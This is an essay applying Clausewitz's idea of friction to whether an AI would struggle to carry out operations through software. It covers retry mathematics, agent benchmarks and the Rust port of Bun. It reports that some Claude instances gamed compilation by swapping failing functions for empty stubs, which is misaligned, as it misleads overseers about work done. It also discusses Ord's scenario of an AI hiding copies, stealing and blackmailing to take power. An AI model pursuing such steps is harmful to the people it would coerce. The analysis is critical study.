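# Whether an AI Meets Less Friction in Digital Operations than in Physical Ones

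## What friction means and why digital work is said to have less of it

In military theory, friction means the small faults, delays and misunderstandings that make a plan harder to carry out than it looked on paper. The Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831) introduced the term to the study of war, and soldiers still use it, often in the phrase "fog and friction". More recently, it has entered the debate about artificial intelligence. An AI system that acts through software, networks and bank accounts does not have to move troops or wait for transport, and some accounts of what such a system might do imply that it would avoid most of the difficulties that spoil human plans. Critics reply that these difficulties would return in other forms, as outages, people whose consent the system needs, defenders, or the system's own mistakes.

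### Clausewitz's concept

Clausewitz's earliest known use of the word "friction" comes from a letter of 29 September 1806 to his future wife, Marie von Brühl, less than three weeks before Napoleon's France defeated Prussia at Jena and Auerstedt. The Prussian army then had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff, and Clausewitz complained that constant friction with other people's opinions was paralysing his teacher, Gerhard von Scharnhorst. Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, traces how Clausewitz extended the idea beyond disagreement among colleagues. By 1811 he had added chance events. In 1812 he sent the Prussian crown prince an essay that listed eight sources of friction, including rumours, the difficulty of keeping an army supplied, and an army's real strength falling short of its recorded strength.

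The best-known account of friction is a short chapter in Clausewitz's *On War*, an unfinished manuscript that his widow published after his death. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," he wrote (J. J. Graham's 1873 translation). His example is a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of the day's journey easily, with post-horses, over four or five leagues of high road. At the last station but one he finds no horses, or very bad ones. The country turns hilly, the roads are poor, night falls, and after much trouble he is glad to reach some miserable lodgings. None of these troubles would have mattered greatly on its own, but they add up.

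An army multiplies friction because it consists of individuals. In theory, a battalion commander answers for the order and discipline unites his men, but in practice the least important of them can cause a delay. Rain turns a three-hour march into one of perhaps eight hours. Friction in a machine occurs at a few points that an engineer can oil, whereas in an army it occurs everywhere and constantly interacts with chance. Clausewitz thought danger and physical exertion made friction so much worse that one might regard them as its greatest causes. He also thought nobody could learn to handle friction from theory alone.

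### Watts's eight sources

*On War* contains no complete list of the sources of friction, and Clausewitz used the German word *Friktion* both for the whole concept and for one of its parts. Watts, a retired US Air Force officer, went through the text to fix both problems and identified eight sources, which differ from the eight Clausewitz listed in 1812. The right-hand column below gives a tentative counterpart for each in an operation that an AI runs through software.

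| Source of friction in Watts's list | What it does in war | Counterpart in a digital operation |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | The threat of death or mutilation clouds thought and action | None for the software; some for people who help it |
| Physical exertion | Exhaustion does the same | None for the software, though hardware wears out |
| Uncertain and imperfect information | Commanders misjudge the situation or hesitate to act | A knowledge gap, which counts separately |
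| Resistance within one's own forces | Many people and machines get in each other's way | Intermediaries, and the AI's own errors |
| Chance events | Accidents upset the timetable | Outages, bugs, lost messages |
| Physical and political limits on force | Distance, time and policy hold violence back | Limits of computing capacity; institutions that refuse consent |
| Interaction with the enemy | An independent will reacts unpredictably | Opponents |
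| Disconnects between ends and means | The method cannot deliver the goal | A flaw in the plan's own reasoning, so not friction |

Watts observed that none of the eight is inherently mechanical, and wrote that all of them come down to things that affect the ability of human beings to think clearly and act effectively. He was arguing that friction would survive the computer age, but this remark is arguably the best theoretical support for the other side. If friction enters a plan through frightened, tired and confused people, a plan that involves fewer people should suffer less of it. However, two of his other arguments don't depend on human frailty, and they apply to a software agent as much as to a general. The first is that information is dispersed, so central planners cannot get everything they would need to know to run an economy better than its markets do. The second is that in nonlinear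 processes, a slight difference between the plan and the actual situation can grow until the outcome is unpredictable.

### Friction and knowledge gaps

A plan can also fail because the planner did not know something it depended on. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus gives the example of Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned largely alone and in secret, and he was badly wrong about whether Ukrainians would fight because informants, spies and senior officers each told their superiors what they wanted to hear. This knowledge gap differs from the friction that Clausewitz's traveller met, since the traveller knew the road, the distance and the hour, and his plan was reasonable.

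One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would have changed if the planner had known the missing fact in advance. If Putin had known that Ukraine would resist, he would have needed a different plan or none at all. The traveller's missing horses are a borderline case, since a warning might have made him set out earlier. But the hills, the bad roads and the dark would have slowed him however much he knew about them.

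This separation of friction from knowledge gaps is stricter than ordinary usage. Elkus treats Putin's failure as friction, Watts has imperfect information third on his list, and the 1812 list begins with insufficient knowledge of the enemy. The separation matters because the remedies differ. Better analysis or more data may close a knowledge gap, and an AI may well be good at that, but neither helps a customer whose bank has suspended transfers. Friction can also cause a knowledge gap. In one of Clausewitz's examples, fog prevents a report from reaching the general. The failure of the report to arrive is friction, and what the general does not know as a result when he makes his next plan is a knowledge gap.

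### Whether enemy action counts

Writers on Clausewitz disagree about whether friction includes what the enemy does. Carlson and Gurantz, in *Clausewitz in Space* (2022), an article on military satellites, define it as anything besides enemy action that unexpectedly impedes the planned use of military power. Their examples are solar storms, shortage of fuel for manoeuvring, poor intelligence and failures of complicated equipment. The chapter on friction in *On War* gives their definition some support, because its examples of horses, fog, rain and straggling soldiers do not depend on the enemy's decisions. Danger is harder to fit into the definition, because in battle it comes mostly from the enemy.

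Watts's seventh item, by contrast, is interaction with the enemy. He took it from a different part of *On War*, the book on the theory of war, where Clausewitz stresses that the opponent has a will of his own. Watts saw that the enemy's unpredictability could be linked to chance, but he kept it as a separate source of friction.

In the margin of his copy of *On War*, the American fighter pilot and military theorist John Boyd accepted that a commander should overcome friction but asked, "why not magnify friction for the adversary commanders?" Garard (2023) reports these notes in *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction* and answers them on Clausewitz's behalf. She reads friction as a condition in which all action in war takes place, so an adversary may create more dangerous or uncertain situations, but nobody can unleash friction itself.

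Boyd and Garard disagree less than it seems when the question is whether an operation will succeed. Boyd's proposal requires only that an opponent can add to the difficulties, and Garard grants this. Watts is close to Boyd on this point, because he thought shifting the balance of friction between the two sides was more important than reducing the total.

This report counts opponents as a source of friction but treats them separately because defenders, unlike outages, may adapt to the person they are obstructing. A single figure for "failed operations" would also not show whether the computers were unreliable or somebody stopped the attempt, a distinction that matters for theories of cyber operations such as Lennart Maschmeyer's.

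### The claim that digital work has less friction

People hoped that new methods would abolish friction before computers existed. In 1804 the Prussian writer Dietrich von Bülow argued that the success of a military operation depended largely on the angle between two lines drawn from the ends of an army's base to its objective. If the angle was ninety degrees or more, he thought, victory was as certain as one could reasonably expect. In the 1990s some American officers predicted that sensors and computers would let commanders "see and understand everything on a battlefield". Watts cited the Gulf War of 1991 as evidence against this prediction. The winning side had the most advanced equipment in the world but, in his judgement, met about as much friction as the Germans had in France in May 1940.

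Later writers have mostly found that technology replaces one kind of friction with another, which Carlson and Gurantz call a frictional tradeoff. They write about space operations. People have called space a frictionless environment, and engineers calculate every movement there precisely, but SpaceX still lost 40 small satellites to a magnetic storm. Gardner (2024) argues in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* that new sensors, networks and autonomous systems appear to reduce some aspects of friction while amplifying others and perhaps adding new ones.

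This evidence is only partly relevant to the AI question because it concerns armies and satellites that use computers. Even with perfect maps, a tank column still has to cross mud. *1+1 ≠ 2*, an essay on military technology, uses the term "digital friction" to mean the unforeseen resistance that digitised systems meet in physical war. The claim about AI concerns operations that take place entirely in software, or that reach outside it only through a message or a payment.

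Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on risks to humanity's survival, argued in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from his book *The Precipice*, that an AI would not need robots to seize power. It could hide thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers, take over many more machines, steal money through them, and then pay, blackmail or persuade people to act for it. Ord saw nothing mysterious in these steps, because human hackers and criminals had already done all of them "using just the Internet". In a similar remark, which Elkus quotes via the science writer Stuart Ritchie, he adds that hackers, scammers and viruses have caused massive system failures without anyone being physically present. Ord noted that no AI system of 2020 could do any of these things.

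The strongest version of this position allows for some steps to go badly. Human criminals do enormous damage online even though they get tired, quarrel, lose their nerve and go to prison. An AI would have the same access without the fatigue or the fear, and could make many attempts at the same time. Its operation could also survive the loss of a copy. Ord describes the backup copies as a way to carry on if someone removes the original. On this view, friction reduces what each attempt achieves, but the total remains large.

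His precedents, however, are all successes. They show that each step is possible, but not how many attempts failed for each one that worked, or how many of the thieves were caught early. They also don't show that any single group has carried out the whole sequence.

### Elkus's objection

Elkus objects that in stories of AI catastrophe, only the humans run into friction. The machines "never encounter any serious difficulties", even though they have no bodies and depend on people for everything they do in the physical world. His main examples are Ritchie's sketch of a machine that reaches its goal through bribery, blackmail and a network of human helpers, and a scenario from the online forum LessWrong in which a language model, built by a company to maximise profit, ends up playing governments against one another. In his reading, both stories mistakenly treat intelligence as power itself,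 rather than as a potential that someone must painstakingly turn into results.

Elkus's evidence concerns people who frustrate the systems and authorities that try to steer them. Uber and Lyft drivers worked together to trigger surge prices from the software that managed them. Much of the traffic that guides decisions in the digital economy comes from fake users and fake clicks, so a machine that learned about people from such data would learn many false things. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the public health authorities could not get enough Americans to wear masks, despite their vast collective knowledge. They would have had to predict how the public would respond as well as design a good policy. Elkus adds that people would also have powerful software to help them against a scheming AI.

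His strongest claim is that moving an operation online does not remove other people from it. It may make the planner more dependent on them, because a planner without hands has to use someone else's, and he considers other people the greatest source of friction. He concedes that this does not decisively refute the catastrophe scenarios.

The argument also has gaps. Its examples are all human planners or fairly simple management software, and it includes no measurement of how a capable AI fares. The charge that the machines meet no friction is not quite fair to Ord, because the backup copies he describes only make sense if some of them will be lost. The pandemic is also an unusually hard case, because masks work as a public measure only if a large share of the population complies. Theft and extortion need only a few victims out of a great many possible ones, and the criminal does not much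 care which. Ord's observation seems most secure for operations like these, and Elkus's argument for plans that need particular people, or whole publics, to behave as predicted.

### Four sources and three questions

The two men disagree about quantities, but neither gives figures for them. Dividing friction by its source helps in looking for those figures. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by operating other software, has to pay a supplier's invoice through a bank's website.

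The website may be down, or the confirmation may get lost. This is friction of the medium, which would remain even if nobody opposed or checked the payment. The bank must also process the transfer, and a manager may have to approve it. Both are intermediaries, meaning people or institutions whose consent or processing the operation needs. A fraud team that tries to detect and stop the payment is an opponent, even though it works for the same bank and even if the invoice is honest. The agent may also enter the wrong amount while everything around it works as designed, which is agent error. If the plan could never have worked, for instance because the account does not hold enough money and the agent failed to add up the figures, the plan's reasoning is flawed, and this does not count as friction.

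Three questions apply to each source: how often an attempt fails, what is lost when it fails, and whether repeating it helps. The failure rate alone is not very informative. A fraudster who loses nothing by ninety-nine failed approaches can make a living from the hundredth if it succeeds, so the damage Ord points to is compatible with a high failure rate.

The answer to the third question depends on the kind of failure. A transient failure may disappear on repetition. If the bank's website is down, for example, the agent can try again in an hour and will probably succeed. A persistent failure recurs on every attempt because its cause has not changed. A manager who refuses on principle will refuse the tenth request as well. The usual formula for retries assumes that each new attempt has a real chance of its own, and repetition raises the odds only to the extent that this is true. A fatal failure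 ends the operation, so an easy second attempt is of no use. The money may go to a stranger who cannot be made to return it, the agent may not notice that anything went wrong, or the fraud team may notice and freeze the account.

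## Exact copies, rehearsal and rollback in software

The technical case for low friction starts from determinism. A program is deterministic if the same starting state and input always produce the same output. The state is everything besides the input that the output depends on, including the program, its settings, the files it reads and the contents of memory. Most of what a computer does is deterministic unless something unpredictable enters the calculation, such as the time of day, a random number or a message from another machine.

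Determinism lets an agent test a plan on a copy of its environment, read the error message, change one thing and run the plan again. If the second run succeeds, the change is almost certainly the reason, because everything else stayed the same. If an attempt damages the copy, the agent can restore it to an earlier recorded state (a rollback). Clausewitz's traveller could not practise the last two stages of his journey on a copy of the road.

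Programmers have everyday tools for copying, rehearsing and undoing work. Version control systems such as Git store successive versions of a project's files, so a programmer can try a change on a separate branch and discard the branch if the change fails. A container packages a program with the libraries and settings it needs, so the program starts under nearly the same conditions on a laptop and in a data centre. Some differences remain because the container still uses the host's hardware and the core of the host's operating system. A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. If a computer crashes after taking £100 from one account but before adding it to another, the database undoes the withdrawal when it restarts.

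Software also runs on systems that people built and can equip with controls. An operator can hold an action until someone approves it, run it first in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment), limit how often it happens and keep a record of it. If the environment consists of data, a test copy can be exact to the last bit. Robots have only approximate counterparts to these controls. A simulator never reproduces the real floor exactly, and a robot's log contains what its sensors registered, which may differ from what was there. An operator also cannot pause a falling load while someone decides what to do, and a drone that stops in mid-air drops to the ground. The contrast is strong for a programmer's own project but weaker for an agent that works through other people's websites, because the agent cannot copy those sites.

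### The port of Bun

Bun is a toolkit for building and running programs in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the language Zig, and it had persistent memory errors. The compiler for another language, Rust, catches many such errors when it converts source code into machine code, before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Anthropic's model Claude to translate all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own product.

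The port was possible because Bun already had a large test suite. The developers had written the tests in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the tests check what Bun does regardless of the language Bun itself is written in. Sumner could run the same tests on both the old and new versions. On Linux the suite contains 60,624 tests, which make nearly 1.39 million checks.

He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, then tried the procedure on 3 of the 1,448 files. On 5 May, with the full translation under way, he wrote on Hacker News that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely" (quoted in the blog post *Opinion on Bun's RIIR*). He could take that risk because the work was on a branch and Bun's users still had the Zig version.

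Claude wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, and at first none of it worked. At one stage the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Sumner's workflow sorted them by the part of the program they came from and divided them among 64 instances of Claude. One instance proposed a fix, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing instances saw only the changed code, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. They caught faults that the compiler had not detected, including one that would have freed the same memory twice.

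Once the program ran, the tests revealed its errors. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and on 14 May the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test to achieve this.

Restoring an earlier state of a project is only safe if nobody else is working in the current one. About two minutes into the full translation, instances that shared one copy of the project started interfering with each other by issuing Git commands that set aside or discard unsaved work. A separate copy for every instance would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned the commands and spread the instances over four copies.

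When something went wrong, Sumner read the output, looked for the fault in the process and had Claude change the instructions. He did not correct the code by hand. He also compared much of the Rust with the original Zig himself, made sure the tests were really running, tried the program on his own machine and decided when to merge the new code. He puts the cost at about $165,000 at the model's normal price, and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

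By 8 July Sumner had fixed all 19 known regressions, which were things that had worked in the old version and failed in the new one. Most came from code that looks identical in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one check in the Zig code also added a file to a list that Bun needs for refreshing web pages during development. Rust drops checks of this kind from release builds, the versions that users receive, so the file was no longer added. Debug builds, which programmers use to look for faults, still worked because they kept the check. In another case Claude had left a placeholder where a number belonged, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit.

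Sumner's count of nineteen is small for a change that added about a million lines, but he made it six weeks before the first official release in Rust. He and four colleagues announced that release in *Bun 1.4* (2026) on 20 August. Two weeks later, his notes for the next version, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), reported fixes for 202 issues. That figure is not a count of porting errors, because the release also added many features and changed others. Version 1.4.2 then fixed two regressions, at least one of which had been introduced in 1.4.1.

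There is some outside evidence that the port worked. Sumner wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had used the Rust version since 17 June and that hardly anyone had noticed. The programmer Simon Willison found Bun version number 1.4.0 in his own copy of the tool when the latest public release was 1.3.14 (Willison, 2026). Prisma, a software company that runs a service on Bun, cites a comparison that ran the same script on both versions, so that the only change was Bun itself. Memory use passed a threshold of 900 mebibytes after about 96 repetitions on the old version, but peaked at roughly 118 mebibytes over 4,096 repetitions on the new one.

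The port had to reproduce an existing program's behaviour, which more than a million automatic checks described. Few operations have this advantage, and an agent that has to win a contract or calm an angry customer has no such description to test against.

### Where the copy stops matching the world

An agent can restore its own files but not anyone else's. It can rehearse an order on a copy of its company's purchasing system, but the copy does not include the supplier's real stock. Rolling the system back after a real order deletes the company's record of the order but does not stop the supplier from packing the goods. A rollback also does not recall a sent email, and nobody can normally reverse a confirmed blockchain transaction. The usual remedy is a compensating action such as a cancellation or a refund, which is a new operation and may itself fail.

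Prisma ran into a small version of this problem with its service, which shuts down idle machines and later restores them. Under the old version of Bun, the program's pool of database connections reliably locked up after a restore. This can happen when the restored machine still lists its connections as open, although the database has since closed them. In Prisma's tests, the Rust version recovered.

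A copy also lacks the people who use the real system. Operators can record live traffic and play it back, but the recording can't show how customers would react to what the new version does differently. A short rehearsal also doesn't show what happens at full scale or after weeks of running. The old Bun lost about 3 megabytes of memory every time a program used its bundler, which combines many source files into a few. A developer who ran it ten times would hardly have noticed. After 2,000 runs, the program occupied 6,745 megabytes of memory, compared with 609 in the new version.

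Some of the state is in settings that are easy to forget to copy. During the port, Sumner forgot to raise the default disk speed of the machine he was renting, and a single slow search command could then stop all disk reads and writes for minutes. A setting also caused the missing file in the release builds. Debug and release builds come from the same source code but use different compiler settings, so a rehearsal on the debug build would have succeeded every time.

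Other faults depend on timing. In a race condition, two operations run at once and the result depends on which finishes first, so the output can vary even when the starting state and input are the same as far as anyone can record. The old Bun could crash when the part of the program that clears unused memory read a value while another part was halfway through changing it. Sumner's team already ran automatic memory checks on every change and tested Bun with generated inputs around the clock, but faults like this one still got through.

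Timing is also a common cause of flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next even though nobody has changed the code. For example, some of Bun's tests take more than a minute, and whether they finish within their time limit may depend on what else the machine is doing. Flakiness makes it harder to debug by changing one thing and running the test again, because when a flaky test passes after a change, the agent cannot tell whether the change fixed the fault or the test passed by chance.

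Even rare accidental failures add up in a large test suite. If each of Bun's 60,624 Linux tests failed by accident once in 100,000 runs, independently of the others, about 45% of complete runs would contain at least one such failure. Bun's real rate may be higher or lower. Its test results switched between passing and failing until the last day of the port, but the builds used different versions of the code, so any of those failures may have been genuine.

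The limits of copying may also affect what an AI becomes good at. A developer can train a system on millions of programming problems because a computer can restart each one from the same state and check the result. Nobody can do the same for negotiating a merger, where one attempt takes months and changes the people involved. Some of the skill should carry over, since careful reading and planning help with both. But an agent that has always had error messages and second attempts may be poor at noticing failure without them.

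The Bun port contains a mild example of this difficulty. When the task was to get every part of the program to compile, some instances of Claude replaced functions that contained errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did none of the functions' work. Sumner stopped the practice by adding a rule for the reviewing instances. How much skill transfers from tasks that a computer can check to tasks that it cannot is an empirical question that one incident does not settle.

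### Websites that vary by design

Ding and Wang (2026) argue more broadly in *Grounded Scaling* that live websites and business software suit people, who tolerate some variation, and that long tasks therefore fail "exponentially" when an agent attempts them there. Part of the variation is deliberate. Search engines shuffle their top results for diversity, shops personalise what they show, and companies run A/B tests that give different visitors different versions of a page. Some sites also try to block automated visitors. An agent that rehearsed on a page yesterday may find it changed today, even if nothing has broken.

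In Ding and Wang's central formula, if each of a task's *k* steps succeeds independently with probability δ, the whole task succeeds with probability δ<sup>*k*</sup>. Their example is an agent that buys supplies in six steps, from finding suppliers to checking the delivery. It completes the purchase 53% of the time at δ = 0.9 and 26% of the time at δ = 0.8. They acknowledge that this arithmetic is standard and present their contribution as a proposal to measure δ for real platforms.

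They call δ "determinism quality", but it measures whether the environment's response leads to a correct outcome. As they point out, a site that gives the same wrong answer every time would score zero, although it is deterministic in the ordinary sense. A site whose answers vary but are always correct would score well. Shuffled search results therefore lower δ only if they lead the agent to a wrong outcome, and a list of the ways sites vary does not show how often that happens.

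Ding and Wang do not measure it either. They put the main interfaces for trade between businesses at 0.6 to 0.8 without giving data for the range, and the platform scores in their worked example are invented for illustration. They propose an experiment on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, but have not run it. The experiment would insert wrong answers, so it could show how well agents cope with errors but not how often real sites produce them. They also cite evidence that agents do worse on long tasks than on short ones. This fits their formula, but it would also be true if the agents made all the mistakes themselves.

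The exponential decline also depends on failures being independent. If one session in ten is broken from the start and the other nine work throughout, each step succeeds 90% of the time on average, and so does the whole task, however long it is. Ding and Wang's analysis allows for this case, which they regard as the condition platforms should aim for.

They also claim that better environments bring exponential returns, while more robust agents bring at most linear returns. The formula does not explain this difference. If an agent learns to recover from half of the bad responses, the success rate per step rises from 0.9 to 0.95 and the six-step purchase succeeds 74% of the time. Halving the number of bad responses would have the same effect.

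For tasks of eight or more steps, Ding and Wang predict a success rate below 50% at δ = 0.9, "even with a generous retry budget". Without retries, the success rate for eight steps is 43%. But if the agent may try each step twice, their formula for retries gives 92%, which is above the 90% at which they promise to retract their position. The 92% assumes that the agent notices when a step has failed and that the failure is transient. A failure caused by an out-of-date stock figure would persist on the second try.

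## When a retry is cheap and when it is not

Ding and Wang's formula for retries assumes that every failed attempt is harmless. It therefore overestimates the chance of success for an agent that has sent its whole budget to the wrong supplier and has no money left for a second attempt. A fuller calculation would include the chance that a failure prevents further attempts, as well as the chance that an attempt succeeds.

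Suppose an operation has *n* steps, all of which must succeed, and the agent may make up to *r* attempts at each. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *f* the chance that a failed attempt is fatal. The chance that an attempt fails but leaves the agent free to try again is then *x* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). The agent completes a step on attempt one with probability *p*, on attempt two with probability *xp*, on attempt three with probability *x*<sup>2</sup>*p*, and so on. These terms form a geometric series, and adding up *r* of them gives the chance of completing the step:

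*s* = *p*(1 − *x*<sup>*r*</sup>)/(1 − *x*)

The whole operation succeeds with probability *s*<sup>*n*</sup>. If no failure is fatal, *s* reduces to 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*r*</sup>, the formula Ding and Wang use. The table shows the results for 20 steps and a 95% success rate per attempt.

| Attempts allowed per step | Share of failures that are fatal | Operation succeeds | Same, with a 1% chance per step of a persistent failure |
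|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes no difference | 36% | 29% |
| 3 | None | 99.8% | 82% |
| 3 | One in five | 81% | 66% |
| Unlimited | One in five | 81% | 66% |
| 3 | All | 36% | 29% |

When no failure is fatal, retrying takes very little extra work. The agent needs about 21 attempts on average to complete the 20 steps, and roughly one extra attempt raises its chance of success from 36% to 99.8%. Much of the case for low friction in software depends on this calculation.

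If one failure in five is fatal, the chance drops to 81%, and more retries do not restore it. As *r* grows, *s* approaches *p*/(*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)), which is about 98.96% in this example, and three attempts come within a hundredth of a percentage point of that limit. If every failure is fatal, being allowed to retry does not help.

The right-hand column adds a 1% chance per step that the failure is persistent, for instance because the supplier has closed its account. The values of *p* and *f* then describe the other 99% of cases. Each step succeeds with probability 0.99*s*, so the operation's chance of success is multiplied by 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.82, however many retries the agent makes. This reduces the chance of success nearly as much as the fatal failures in the third row do, since one-fifth of a 5% failure rate is also 1% per step.

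In a long operation, the failures that retrying can't fix therefore matter far more than the overall failure rate. Halving the ordinary failures in the second row would raise 99.8% to 99.97%, while halving the persistent ones would raise 82% to 90%.

### Attempts that resemble each other

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that a failure doesn't change the chance that the next attempt succeeds. This assumption is often false. An agent that misreads a form will probably misread it again, because neither the form nor the agent has changed. If all of the 5% of failures are of this kind, the first attempt at a step still succeeds 95% of the time, but retrying never helps, and the 20-step operation succeeds 36% of the time instead of 99.8%.

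Dependence can also help. If the error message explains what went wrong, the next attempt has a better chance than the last. If one outage makes five steps fail, waiting once may fix all five. But if a bank locks an account after several wrong passwords, each further attempt is more dangerous, so *f* rises.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) shows how far real agents depart from the assumption. The researchers had 18 models attempt 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, 20 times each. They reset the databases to the same starting state before every attempt, and a program checked afterwards for wrong, missing or extra changes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. If every attempt at every task had independently had a 66.5% chance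 of success, it would have completed only about 3 tasks in 10,000 on all 20.

The model's failures were therefore concentrated in particular tasks. It almost never failed on about half of the tasks, and it succeeded in roughly 36% of attempts on the rest. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on a single attempt 51.7% of the time. If its attempts were independent, 20 failures in a row would be almost impossible at that rate, yet it failed all 20 attempts on about 11% of the tasks.

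A clearer example comes from *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis. On one group of tasks, the share that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got right at least once in three attempts equalled the share it got right all three times. The model therefore got each task either right every time or wrong every time, so a retry never helped. More than three attempts might have revealed some variation.

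### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers who test an agent several times on the same task report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k*, the chance that all of them do. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> and pass^*k* is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 12.5% chance of succeeding all three times.

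In practice *p* is unknown, so evaluators estimate both measures from a larger number of runs. If an agent succeeded in *c* of *m* runs, the share of all possible selections of *k* runs that contain no success is C(*m* − *c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The estimate of pass@*k* is one minus this share. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives the estimate of pass^*k* as C(*c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*). A large gap between the two measures means the agent can find a solution but does not do so reliably. Further training might close the gap, though *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that pass@*k* neither predicts nor limits what a model can do after training.

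The measure that matters depends on the operation. A company paying 500 salaries needs every payment to go through correctly, while a fraudster who needs one victim only has to succeed once. The retry formula combines both requirements, because the agent must complete every step but needs only one successful attempt at each.

The fraudster's chance of success also depends heavily on *f*. Suppose each approach to a possible victim has a 1% chance of working. If failures have no consequences for him, 100 approaches give him a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give him 95%. If one failed approach in fifty leads to his arrest, his chance stays below about 34% however many people he approaches. Ord's precedents, the hackers and criminals who succeed online, fit the first case much better. How closely an AI's operations would resemble that case depends largely on who notices the failures.

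A high pass@*k* is also less useful in a live business than in a test. Li, Ko and colleagues wiped the databases after each attempt, so 19 wrong refunds did not affect the twentieth attempt. Many of the failed attempts ended normally after making changes that the system accepted. In a live business, those changes would remain, and somebody would have to identify the one good attempt.

### The lost reply

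So far the agent has always known whether an attempt succeeded. Now suppose it orders a bank to pay a supplier £10,000, and the connection drops before the bank replies. The order may never have reached the bank, the bank may have paid but its confirmation was lost, or the order may be in a queue and go through an hour later. The agent can't tell which of these happened. If it repeats the order, it may pay twice, and if it does nothing, the supplier may never receive the money.

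The dropped connection is friction of the medium. It leaves the agent not knowing whether its request went through, much as fog kept information from the general in Clausewitz's example. The agent cannot work this out by reasoning better, because it has no evidence either way.

A well-known thought experiment, the Two Generals' Problem, shows how deep the difficulty goes. Two allied generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They win if they attack together, and a general who attacks alone loses his army. They can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. One general sends word to attack at dawn, but he dare not move until he knows the message arrived. His ally sends a confirmation, and now the ally dare not move until he knows that the confirmation arrived. The following argument shows that no further exchange of messages can settle the matter for certain:

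1. Suppose some exchange of messages guarantees that the generals always make the same choice, and that they attack if every messenger gets through. Take the shortest exchange that does this. It contains at least one message, since otherwise they could never have agreed on a time.
2. Consider the final message. No reply follows it, so its sender never learns whether it arrived, and he must act the same way in either case.
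3. The exchange guarantees that both generals make the same choice. The receiver must therefore also act the same way whether the final message arrives or not.
4. The final message thus makes no difference, and the generals could leave it out. That would give them a shorter exchange that still works, which contradicts the choice of the shortest one in step 1.

The argument rules out a guarantee, but the odds can still be very good. If each messenger has an independent one-in-three chance of being captured, at least one of ten will get through 99.998% of the time. A payment is also easier to arrange than a joint attack, because the bank can pay without knowing whether the agent has heard about it, and the two do not have to act at the same moment. The agent needs a way to repeat the order without risking a second payment.

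### Keys, checks and waiting

Some actions are idempotent by nature. Changing a customer's address to 5 Mill Lane has the same effect whether the agent does it once or three times, whereas adding £5 to her balance does not. To make other actions safe to repeat, a service can accept an idempotency key, a code that the agent attaches to a request and sends again with every retry. A bank, for example, stores the key with the result of a payment order. If another order arrives with the same key, the bank returns the stored result without paying again, so the agent can repeat the order until it gets an answer.

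Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how AI agents handle lost replies, with and without such keys. Li built six simulated services, including billing, email and a ticket system, deliberately caused faults in them and recorded every effect of the agents' actions. The tests covered nine models and 25,930 runs. Most of the services did not accept keys at first, but the agents could usually look up what had happened.

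When an action had gone through and only the confirmation was missing, the six strongest models carried it out twice in 0.5% of cases. They nearly always checked the service's records before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of cases.

Checking often failed to prevent duplicates when the original request was slow. When a request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, the six strongest models duplicated the action 56% of the time, because they checked too early, found nothing and sent the request again. The rate was 74% when the network delivered a request twice. In that case the agent received an ordinary confirmation and had no reason to check.

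Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of the slow request. The proof compares two cases. In the first, the order has vanished, and in the second, it will arrive after a very long delay. The agent sees a timeout and an empty payment record in both. If it always gets the supplier paid in the first case, it must at some point send the order again. It will also do so in the second, because it has seen exactly the same things, and the supplier will be paid twice. The proof fails only if the agent knows the longest possible delay and can wait that long before it checks.

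Waiting worked well in Li's tests when the delay was short and fixed. When a request needed 90 seconds and the program waited 120 seconds before checking on it, the request took effect exactly once in 99% of runs. When the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour achieved this in only 84% of runs, and the average run took almost 50 minutes. Under the same delays, agents using idempotency keys reached 92% in about a minute.

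In one set of tests, offering keys on every action that needed one cut duplicates from 28% to 4% across all faults. The remaining duplicates came from mistakes in using the keys. In the tests with delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Duplicates did result from 68% of the 56 retries whose original request had no key, and from both retries that used a new key.

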